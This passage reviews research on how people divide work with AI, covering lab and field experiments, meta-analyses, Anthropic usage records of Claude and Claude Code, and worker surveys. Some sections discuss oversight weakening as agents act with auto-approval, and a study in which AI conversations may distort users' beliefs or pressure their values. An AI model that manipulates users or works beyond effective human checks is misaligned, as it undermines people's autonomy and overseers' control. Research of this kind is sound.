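Teams that delegated more of the writing produced better text but fewer advertisements, and their text was more similar to other teams'. People chose how much to delegate, so these differences may reflect the kind of person who delegates. A bored participant, for example, might have let the AI write and also submitted fewer advertisements.

Ju and Aral report no measure of personal autonomy or felt control. The share of text a person types is a poor substitute, because someone could type a tenth of the words and still decide everything the advertisement says, or type most of them while following the AI's suggestions.

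### Matching personalities

The instructions for each of the 1,258 AI partners set a randomly chosen high or low level of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2026) examined how these traits fitted the personalities of the AIs' human partners, who had made 7,266 of the advertisements.

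The three strongest effects on overall quality came from bad matches. The worst pairing was extraverted people with a conscientious AI, followed by conscientious people with an agreeable AI and neurotic people with a conscientious AI. Ju and Aral suggest that a compliant AI carries out an assertive person's plan efficiently without questioning whether the plan is good.

The chat logs only weakly support the compliance explanation. An agreeable AI pushed back in 0.3 per cent of its messages to conscientious people, and a less agreeable one in 0.4 per cent. Both rates are so low that the difference in quality is hard to attribute to disagreement. The explanation also fits poorly with the finding that conscientious people wrote better text with a conscientious AI than with a less conscientious one.

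If Ju and Aral are right, a company that adjusts an AI's personality also affects who leads the work. An AI that objects more often gives the user more reason to reconsider a plan, even if the user still makes every decision. After the task, participants rated communication, mutual support, the balance of contributions and other aspects of teamwork, but not autonomy.

### New products at Procter & Gamble

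*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports results for 791 professionals in a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. Of these, 776 completed all the surveys. In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, participants developed ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one specialist in research and development and one from the commercial side.

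Expert judges then scored the proposals without knowing how people had worked. The table shows how proposal quality and positive emotions compared with those of the group working alone without AI, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread.

| | Quality | Proposals in the top 10% | Rise in positive emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 0 | 5.8% | 0 |
| Pair, no AI | +0.24 | 9.5% | +0.27 |
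| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% | +0.46 |
| Pair, with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% | +0.64 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a second person to someone who had AI hardly changed the average quality of proposals. It may have raised the chance of an outstanding proposal from 7.7 to 15.0 per cent, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Among people working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose marketing ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Employees who rarely worked on new products gained almost nothing from working in a pair without AI, but improved by 0.32 standard deviations when they worked alone with AI.

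The pairs showed a similar pattern. Those working without AI tended to make either strongly technical or strongly commercial proposals, probably because one member's outlook had prevailed, while most proposals from pairs with AI fell in between. The AI may therefore have shifted influence from the dominant colleague to the other, even though it had no authority.

A company that stopped pairing specialists because of these results would be taking a risk. The judges scored early proposals, and a researcher's knowledge may matter more later, when someone has to find out why a promising product doesn't work.

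The researchers and the company decided who worked with whom, but let participants choose what to use the AI for. Only 38 per cent used the prompts that the researchers recommended. Many submitted proposals in which more than three-quarters of the sentences came from the AI, while others used none. In either case they had formal authority over the proposal, but their real authority is harder to judge, because someone who copies a paragraph may have spent an hour steering the AI towards it.

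One result suggests that people judged their ideas less well with AI. Everyone came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people with AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* gives several possible reasons, including that AI tends to affirm what people already think and that people may not absorb ideas they developed with its help. AI users still chose better ideas on average, because they had better ones to choose from.

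The emotional results need some caution. Participants reported their enthusiasm, energy and excitement before and after the task. Those with AI became more positive and also reported less anxiety, frustration and distress. But people had enrolled to learn about generative AI, so those who didn't get to use it may have been disappointed, while those who did also had an hour's training in a new tool. Someone can also be excited by a tool that is doing most of their thinking, and the surveys did not measure autonomy.

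### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The Procter & Gamble experiment compared working with AI to working without it. In a separate experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters algorithmic recommendations. This experiment also varied the AI's quality, to test the prediction that people make less effort as it improves.

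The recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability. The data came from an international test of adult skills, according to the writer Ethan Mollick, quoted in Jason Collins's *Human-AI collaboration: is it better when the human is asleep at the wheel?* (2024). Dell'Acqua could therefore check the recruiters' judgements against real scores, which employers can rarely do with hiring decisions.

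According to Big Think, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than recruiters with the weaker AI. They also didn't improve with practice, while recruiters with the weaker AI got better at both the task and working with the AI.

Dell'Acqua fixed the roles in both groups, with the AI recommending and the recruiter deciding, so the difference in the recruiters' behaviour came from the quality of the advice. An employer could respond by choosing a weaker AI, which is sometimes the best choice in Athey and colleagues' model, or by letting the better AI decide. Comparing the two groups doesn't show which option is better, because the better AI might have outperformed both groups if nobody had overruled it.

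Dell'Acqua measured accuracy, speed, effort and confidence, but not autonomy itself. But blind agreement is a sign of weakened personal autonomy in Buijsman and colleagues' sense. Looking back at the experiment, the HBS AI Institute asks whether a "perfect" partner slowly erodes the skills that oversight requires. A task of 44 résumés is long enough to reveal lapses in attention, but too short to test whether a recruiter with ten years' experience would lose her skill.

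### Algorithms that hand out work

Recruiters could reject the AI's advice, but warehouse workers are expected to collect the goods on the list they receive. Bai, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, tested whether it matters to such workers if the list comes from a person or an algorithm. The experiment ran for 15 days in 2019 with 50 workers at a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the Olin Blog (2021).

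Workers who received their lists from the algorithm considered the assignment fairer. McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports that they were also 15.56 to 17.86 per cent more efficient. The effects lasted beyond the first day, and Bai and colleagues found them again in a different group of warehouse workers.

This effect didn't depend on the algorithm dividing the work better. The researchers, quoted in the UCLA Anderson Review, describe a framing effect in which people work harder when an algorithm "seemingly" drives the process. Workers who suspect a supervisor of giving the easy lists to friends may be relieved to get theirs from an algorithm.

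Neither group of workers chose its own lists, so the experiment compares two sources of assignments. It can't show whether workers would have preferred a say in what they were assigned. The reported results concern fairness and productivity, and a worker can think an assignment is fair without having any control over it.

At Peru's environmental enforcement agency, an algorithm did worse than managers at assigning cases to analysts. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. The share of cases that analysts finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm, which replaced the managers' discretion in matching cases to analysts.

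The type of work may explain why the two experiments differ. Lists of goods are much alike, but an enforcement case may suit an analyst who knows the industry or has dealt with the company before. A manager who knows the analysts' backgrounds can assign such cases better than software that lacks this information.

Ferreira and Cermeño León also gave some cases a suggested completion date, which raised the share finished on time by about 4 percentage points. This gain was nearly as large as the loss from taking the assignment of cases away from managers, and a suggested date leaves analysts free to plan their own week. The study's main outcome was timely completion, which does not measure whether analysts felt more or less autonomous under either arrangement.

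Knowing that an algorithm is involved can also reduce productivity. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* reports a field experiment in which a company used AI to assess employees' performance and recommend improvements. The better feedback made employees more productive, but telling them it came from an AI made them less productive. Employees may resent being assessed by an algorithm even if they welcome one that assigns tasks impartially.

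This gives the employer, who decides what the AI does and what to disclose, an incentive to conceal the AI's part in the feedback. Concealment would be bad for personal autonomy even if it raised output, because an employee who thinks the advice comes from an experienced supervisor can't sensibly decide how much weight to give it. However, the experiment's two effects concern productivity, not autonomy.

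### Pooled results for older systems

Combining results from experiments this varied requires a *meta-analysis*, a statistical method for pooling many studies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well humans performed alone, the AI performed alone, and the two performed together. The advertising and Procter & Gamble experiments would not have qualified because neither tested the AI alone.

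The pooled measure is *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive g means the human and AI together did better than the comparison given in the table.

| Results included | Compared with | Pooled effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All | Humans alone | +0.64 |
| All | The better of human or AI alone | −0.23 |
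| Decision tasks | The better of the two | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | The better of the two | +0.19 |
| Human better than AI | The better of the two | +0.46 |
| AI better than human | The better of the two | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average an organisation would have got better results by using either people or AI alone, whichever performed better. Combinations did worse than the better of the two on decision tasks, in which people chose among fixed options. The gain on creation tasks, such as writing, is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

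The −0.23 figure may slightly exaggerate the loss. The side that scores higher in an experiment has often been a little lucky, so its score tends to overstate its true ability.

Two tasks from a study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss illustrate the last two rows. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. With photographs of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust their own judgement.

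Who makes the final decision may also explain the results. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a human made it after seeing the AI's output. A human who is better at the task than the AI can use its good advice and ignore the bad, but a human who is worse at the task can still overrule the AI. The loss of 0.54 therefore largely reflects humans having the final say over a better AI, and it is little evidence about arrangements such as selective automation.

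Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the work to the human and the AI beforehand. Their average was +0.22, but with so few results it was far from statistically significant.

The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that most of the studies didn't tell participants whether their decisions had been right. Those that did had somewhat better results. AI explanations were associated with gains over the better partner working alone when people also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. An explanation is plausibly more useful to someone who can find out whether it was right, but the studies differed in other ways too, and feedback alone hadn't helped Fügener and colleagues' participants to delegate.

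### Newer pooled estimates

Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were not generative AI. The same three researchers have since published a meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and updates itself as new papers appear (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers. As of 26 October 2026, the new meta-analysis included 1,955 results from 420 papers.

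Humans with generative AI did better than humans alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. It is lower than the earlier −0.23, but the margins of error overlap widely, so it doesn't show that combinations have become worse.

It does show that the shortfall isn't limited to the older classifiers. On average, systems that can discuss a problem have so far not combined better with people than systems that only display a label.

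Teams did better by both standards when the human and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This agrees with the laboratory results on selective automation, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the comparison is exploratory. Researchers may divide the work mainly in tasks that are easy to divide. Doing better could also mean a smaller loss relative to the better partner, so the finding doesn't mean that divided work beats that partner alone.

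Crowdworkers, such as those on Mechanical Turk, benefited less from AI than other participants did. Many of the laboratory experiments recruited crowdworkers, so they may underestimate how much AI helps people in their own jobs.

The AI agents could have misread papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so it covers models older than the best ones of late 2026. With newer models, leaving the final decision to a human may reduce accuracy more, as Agarwal and colleagues estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol.

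Both meta-analyses pool only performance measures. A human-AI combination that does slightly worse than the AI alone would count as a failure, even if it kept a doctor in practice or gave a patient someone to question. Whether such benefits are worth the lost accuracy depends on the case and can't be determined from the effect sizes.

### Which roles researchers study

A pooled result also depends on which arrangements researchers choose to test. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 54 studies from 53 papers that described their subject as human-AI teams. Tests of the peer-to-peer model, if there are any, should appear in this literature.

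In the largest group, with 18 studies, one AI makes a recommendation and one human then makes the final decision. Hughes and Habli call this the "AI Assistant". In one study, an AI suggested the breed of dog in a photograph and a person chose the answer. Most of the "teams" in the 2024 meta-analysis also worked this way.

Across all 54 studies, humans managed others in 20 and AI did so in two. AI advised in 32, and humans advised in four. Researchers have thus mostly studied humans as managers and AI as an adviser, which leaves little evidence on what happens to people whom an AI directs.

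Some studies used arrangements closer to the peer-to-peer model. Hughes and Habli coded 22 studies as having team members share the leadership and three more as having them take turns at it. In one, an AI navigator worked with a human pilot and a human photographer on simulated reconnaissance flights, and each led their own part of the job. In several others, a person and an AI played *Rocket League*, a football game with cars, and either could score.

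Many of these shared-leadership studies used games or simulations. They can show that people and AI can coordinate without a single leader, but not who would be accountable for a bad loan or a missed diagnosis if a bank or hospital shared authority in the same way.

None of the 54 studies involved negotiation, in which humans and AI start from opposing positions and have to reach agreement. Yet a peer, unlike an assistant, might disagree with a person and maintain its position. This could correct the person's mistakes or wear down their judgement. Experiments in which people are free to ignore the AI's advice can't show which is more likely.

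## Records of deployed AI systems in use

Records of ordinary use can show how people divide work with AI when no experimenter has decided in advance what each may do, but a handful of companies hold most of these records. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reports in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that in spring 2026 it let three outside groups, including Shao and colleagues' laboratory at Stanford University, investigate their own questions using its data.

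### Who leads in conversations with Claude

Shao and colleagues analysed 249,834 conversations that people on Anthropic's consumer plans had with Claude between 25 April and 9 May 2026. A Claude model read each conversation and placed it on the Human Agency Scale.

The human led (H4) in 72 per cent of the conversations that the model could place on the scale. The AI worked alone or with minimal human input (H1 and H2) in 18.2 per cent. Equal partnership (H3) and continuous human involvement (H5) together made up the other 9.8 per cent.

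The split varied a great deal by task:

| Task | Share in which the AI worked mostly alone (H1 and H2) |
|---|---|
| Creating presentation slides | 58.7% |
| Converting document formats | 53.3% |
| Creating spreadsheets | 42.9% |
| Personal medical guidance | 4.9% |
| Troubleshooting consumer hardware | 4.2% |

Shao and colleagues explain that someone who wants slides contributes little after the first prompt, and that mistakes in slides are easy to fix. Someone repairing a printer has to contribute more, because Claude can't see which light is blinking. But a user who reports the light and then presses whatever button Claude names is mostly following instructions, even if the conversation counts as human-led.

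In nearly every kind of task, conversations ranged across the whole scale. Shao and colleagues conclude that users decide from one conversation to the next how much control to keep. But some of the variation may come from differences between tasks of the same kind. Converting a one-page letter and a manual full of broken tables both count as document conversion, but the manual will need more human input however much control the user wants.

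Few users addressed Claude as they would a colleague. The model classified 81.5 per cent of conversations as "blunt", meaning the user gave terse commands with no softening language. But about half of all conversations ran into difficulty, and in 78.7 per cent of those, users behaved more like partners, taking active steps to recover such as supplying missing text or correcting a mistake. Challenging Claude's reasoning was among the most successful responses and led to progress about four times in five.

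In *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI*, Saqr, Misiejuk and López-Pernas (2025) found less negotiation in a much smaller set of records, coded by human readers. The records were prompts that students on a network-science course wrote while using language models to generate datasets. The students gave general instructions in 249 prompts and specified details in 239, but disagreed with the AI's output in only 57. Saqr and colleagues call this iterative ordering rather than negotiation. The assignments asked for datasets that met given criteria, which may have encouraged students to give orders.

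### What changes as the stakes rise

The model also rated how much was at stake in each conversation, judging how hard the result would be to undo, who would see it and how much harm a mistake could do. About a third of the conversations involved no task that it could rate. The rest divided as follows:

| Stakes | Example | Share of rated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private notes | 20% |
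| Operational | A document for one's own team | 24% |
| Consequential | A carefully worded email to a client | 44% |
| High-stakes | A contract with legal liability | 12% |

About 24 per cent of conversations about legal and financial matters were high-stakes. These records appear to contradict earlier research suggesting that people mostly keep consequential work for themselves.

People put in more effort when the stakes were higher. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and requests became more precise as the stakes rose. The share of conversations in which people used Claude's output unchanged fell from 21 to 13 per cent.

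People substantially adapted the AI's output in 46 per cent of conversations about ephemeral tasks, 49 per cent about operational tasks and 60 per cent about consequential tasks, but only 52 per cent about high-stakes tasks. The share of conversations in which they mainly asked for explanations rose from 11 per cent for consequential tasks to 21 per cent for high-stakes ones.

Shao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that users examine the output most closely when the stakes are highest, but they also warn that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. Suppose a tenant asks Claude to draft a reply to an eviction notice. She may be unable to improve a legal argument, so asking what it means is a sensible first step. If she then takes the draft to a lawyer, she has used Claude carefully, but if she sends it as it is, she has made the final decision without being able to judge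 it. The records end with the chat, so they can't show which people usually do.

### Problems with the labels

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic gives researchers only totals and short descriptions of groups of conversations, so Shao and colleagues never saw the conversations the model labelled. They tested each question beforehand on ten conversations from a public collection, where the model at first agreed with their own labels only 56 per cent of the time. They then reworded the questions until it agreed every time. Because they fitted the wording to so few conversations, the model may agree with them much less often on others.

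Anthropic acknowledges that results depend on how researchers phrase a question, and that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Some questions worked on the public collection but produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) says the company withheld all answers to one question from a group at Oxford because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had distorted them.

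On the Human Agency Scale, H3 (equal partnership) requires that the human and the AI do better together than either would alone. A transcript can't show this, so equal partnership may look rarer than it is. H4 requires only that the AI need human input, which is true of nearly every chat. The 72 per cent is therefore good evidence that people stay involved in their conversations with Claude, but weaker evidence that they make the important decisions.

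The sample also leaves out business customers, so it doesn't cover workers such as a loan officer using a system that her bank bought and configured. She has less freedom to choose her role than someone chatting at home.

### Agents that write code

The sample also excludes Claude Code, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

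This resembles the arrangement Licklider hoped for in 1960, in which people set the goal and the computer works out how to reach it. But Claude made about 30 per cent of the planning decisions, which include what counts as finished, so users had given up part of the right to set the goal. It is also hard to tell from an average which decisions mattered, because a user who made only one planning decision might have made the one that determined all the others.

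People with more expertise in the task got more work out of each instruction. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. An accountant who has never programmed can be an expert in this sense if she can tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong. When she lets Claude take 12 actions on its own, she may have more control over the result than a novice who checks every action without understanding it.

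Experts also succeeded more often. By Anthropic's strictest standard, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15 per cent of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people with at least intermediate expertise. When a session ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices gave up without any code written, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of everyone else. But the model rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well for other reasons could have made its user look more expert.

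The product people use seems to influence how much they delegate to Claude. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chatbot and Cowork, another agent product. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more to Claude Code on the same tasks. For example, people who wanted a blog post typically went through 13 rounds with Claude in chat or Cowork but gave Claude Code a single prompt.

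A gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same class of model, so a more capable model can't fully explain it. People who already want to delegate may choose Claude Code, or its design may encourage delegation. If the design matters, Anthropic's product designers help define the roles of user and AI, even when users feel they are choosing freely.

### Whether experience brings more autonomy

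Anthropic examined the effect of experience on machine autonomy in a report of February 2026. At the time, Claude Code by default asked for permission before each action. jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the report, gives these figures:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude could act without asking | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted Claude | 5% | about 9% |

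Experienced users thus let Claude make more small decisions without approval but also interrupted it more often. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, asking permission is level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves. With automatic approval, Claude is closer to level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the human, except that the user can still interrupt. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users tended to interrupt when something seemed unusual.

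Growing trust may not explain all of the increase in automatic approval. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic cautions that some people may have wanted Claude to act more independently from the start and changed the setting once they knew the product.

The longest 0.1 per cent of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

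By August 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company replaced approval of each action with auto mode as the default on most plans, so new users on those plans start with a setting that experienced users previously had to choose.

More experienced users of the chatbot seem to delegate less to it. The Economic Index separates *automation*, in which the user gives an order or passes back corrections, from *augmentation*, in which the user develops the work with Claude, checks it or learns from it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reported that augmentation made up 52 per cent of conversations in November 2025 and automation 45 per cent. The Business Engineer, a newsletter, reported shares of 53 and 44 per cent for February 2026.

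In the March edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The long-standing users more often developed work with Claude and less often simply gave it orders. The Business Engineer puts the difference in orders at 8.7 percentage points. After allowing for task type, country and other factors, Anthropic found that long-standing users' conversations were about 4 points more likely to succeed.

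These users may have learned to work with Claude or been different from the start. Early adopters often had technical jobs, and people who found Claude useless had probably left before Anthropic drew its sample. The average can also change without anyone changing their habits, because new users bring simpler requests.

The chatbot and coding agent results are compatible if experienced users mainly change how they supervise. A coder who lets Claude run and stops it when it goes wrong and a writer who revises a draft through ten rounds of chat are both steering the work. Machine autonomy rises for the coder and falls for the writer, but both may keep much the same control over what they produce.

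### More output than people can read

To stop an agent at the right moment, someone has to be paying attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees did. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many instead began building tools to track the agents' work.

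In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an employee in this position has formal authority over every document, but real authority only over those she examines. Her output still rises, and Wilmers and colleagues found that individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. Anthropic builds and sells these agents, so other employers may be far from this ratio.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this kind of "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who receive a stream of requests for approval stop reading them closely. Agents produce plans, commands and files faster than anyone can check them, so users fall back on shortcuts. Some experienced programmers, for instance, assume code is correct if it passes its tests. Because the agent does the work, its supervisors also get less practice in the skills they need to judge that work.

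They recommend that developers make the software slow users down at important moments, and that employers rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue, and preserve their skills. Some of these measures resemble the remedies Buijsman and colleagues proposed for decision support.

Mitchell and colleagues rely on other people's research, much of it about older automation or chatbots. The 97 per cent approval rate fits their account of inattentive users, but it would also be high if most requests were for safe, routine commands. The higher rate of interruptions among experienced users is some evidence against the idea that people gradually stop supervising. Neither figure measures whether users caught the mistakes that mattered.

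### Conversations that may disempower people

People also ask AI about their relationships, health and beliefs, where no test can show that the answer is right. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, again using a model to label them. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

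For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about wildlife. It could also write a public comment for her that misstates her position, and she might submit it because she is short of time.

This definition is close to Buijsman and colleagues' condition of authenticity but gives less weight to competence. Sharma and colleagues don't count a lost skill as disempowering unless a person needs it to perceive the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS hasn't lost power over her life. Deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself either.

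A transcript seldom shows what a user values or what they do afterwards, so the study mainly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. Severe potential was rare. Its most common form, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which makes harm more likely.

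In one pattern, people asked Claude, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, what to write to a romantic partner, and they seem to have sent its messages word for word. Some people who sent such messages later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". In another pattern, people called Claude titles such as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, which reverses the master-slave model at the human's request.

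Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They generally rate a conversation before they have seen its results, so someone may approve of a message the AI drafted and later wish she had written it herself. She may also want to be told what to do, as Sharma and colleagues recognise. Either way, a company that trains its AI to earn immediate approval may be rewarding behaviour that weakens people's autonomy. In a separate test, even a scoring model trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

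Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Claude's behaviour may have changed, or different people may be submitting ratings, or users may trust AI to a different degree.

### Doctors who lost the help of AI

Medical records can sometimes show whether someone has become worse at working without AI, because doctors may do the same procedure with and without it. Chat records can't show this. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres where experienced doctors use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

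At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths during the examination. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

| Examinations without AI | Number | Share that found at least one adenoma |
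|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 22.4% |

The drop of 6 percentage points was statistically significant, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. It persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less attentive and less motivated when they work without the AI.

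No centre went without AI for comparison, so other changes over the same period could have contributed to the fall in detection. Total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may miss more because they are tired or hurried. The patients may also have had fewer adenomas. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in about 25 per cent of examinations, below the earlier rate without it. AI usually raises detection, so this low figure suggests that a loss of skill may not be the only cause.

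Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may have become less watchful rather than less skilled. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to lose such a skill. A doctor who has stopped scanning the edges of the screen could probably recover the habit quickly, but one who no longer recognises a flat adenoma would need retraining. Researchers could separate these explanations by introducing AI at randomly chosen centres, withdrawing it later, and following the doctors long enough to see whether they recover.

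People may not be able to report such a decline themselves. For the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude. Of these users, 68 per cent said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic notes that skills could still be eroding, because people were assessing themselves. An endoscopist would have the same difficulty, because she can't see from the screen which adenomas she has missed.

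## Surveys of workers and firms, and software that manages people

Researchers can use surveys to learn how people would prefer to work with AI. They can also survey workers who get their shifts, routes or targets from software they never chose to use.

### How much involvement workers want

Shao and colleagues introduced the Human Agency Scale in a 2025 survey. They started with a US Department of Labor database that divides 923 occupations into nearly 19,000 tasks. They kept the tasks that people do regularly and can complete on a computer, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. One of these tasks, for credit analysts, is to study financial statements and determine how risky a loan would be.

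Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues recruited workers through LinkedIn, Prolific and Upwork. Each worker described their job in a short spoken interview and then rated tasks from their occupation that they had done before. After dropping occupations with fewer than ten respondents, the researchers had answers from 1,500 workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. They also had 52 AI researchers and practitioners rate how much human involvement each task required, given what AI could do at the time.

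Equal partnership (H3) was the level workers most often wanted in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mainly chose H5, continuous human involvement. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5 per cent of tasks, the same level for 26.9 per cent, and a lower one for 25.6 per cent. The experts thought AI could do most tasks alone in 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents, and workers and experts often disagreed most about these occupations.

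Many workers who wanted to stay involved also welcomed automation. Shao and colleagues asked workers how much they would want an AI to do a task for them if it could do it completely. The average answer was favourable for 46.1 per cent of tasks, and the most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the average was favourable for only 17.1 per cent of tasks. One worker in that field wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but did not want it to create content.

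These figures are less precise than they look, because an average task had at most about eight ratings. People also disagreed widely about the same task. After Shao and colleagues allowed for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks explained only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in how much people wanted automation. AI agents have also improved a great deal since early 2025, so experts would probably now rate fewer tasks as needing a person.

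### Why people who want a partner still give orders

A year later, Shao and colleagues found that people led 72 per cent of the conversations with Claude that could be placed on the scale, which seems to contradict the survey. The survey's wording partly explains the difference. The question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", and H3 was labelled "Moderate Collaboration Needed". A credit analyst could choose H3 because she expects the AI to make mistakes, without wanting it to have an equal say. For the same reason, the gap between workers and experts may partly reflect different opinions about what AI can do, as well as a wish for control.

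The two studies also measured different things. An occupation could count as H3 even if its workers chose other levels for many of their tasks, and the survey gave rare occupations as much weight as common ones. Chatbot records give the most weight to the people who use the chatbot most. When Shao and colleagues compared their survey with Claude usage from around the start of 2025, the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of that usage.

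Someone can also share a project equally with an AI while giving it orders at every step. The credit analyst might want the AI to draft half of her report, and use a series of short commands to get that draft. A chatbot normally responds only after the user writes, so she couldn't easily use one as a partner that contacts her when it detects a problem.

In the interviews, workers described something closer to human-led use than "equal partnership" suggests. About 23 per cent imagined AI systems with specific roles, such as checking the quality of laboratory data, and another 23 per cent imagined a supportive assistant. One of them wanted "an assistant who is doing research for me", but would review every answer.

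### What people expect of an AI colleague

In July and August 2026, Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees about 75 qualities that might make a good co-worker. Of these employees, 732 rated how important the qualities were in a human, and the other 802 rated how important they were in an AI. Each person rated about half of the list.

People wanted an AI to do much of what the peer-to-peer model describes. They gave high priority to an AI that admits uncertainty, shows where its information came from and disagrees when it should. "I don't need a lap dog or yes man!" one wrote. They were less willing to give it authority, and wanted humans to take ownership of the result much more than they wanted AI to. In 59 per cent of their explanations for rating AI low on this and similar qualities, people said that accountability had to stay with humans.

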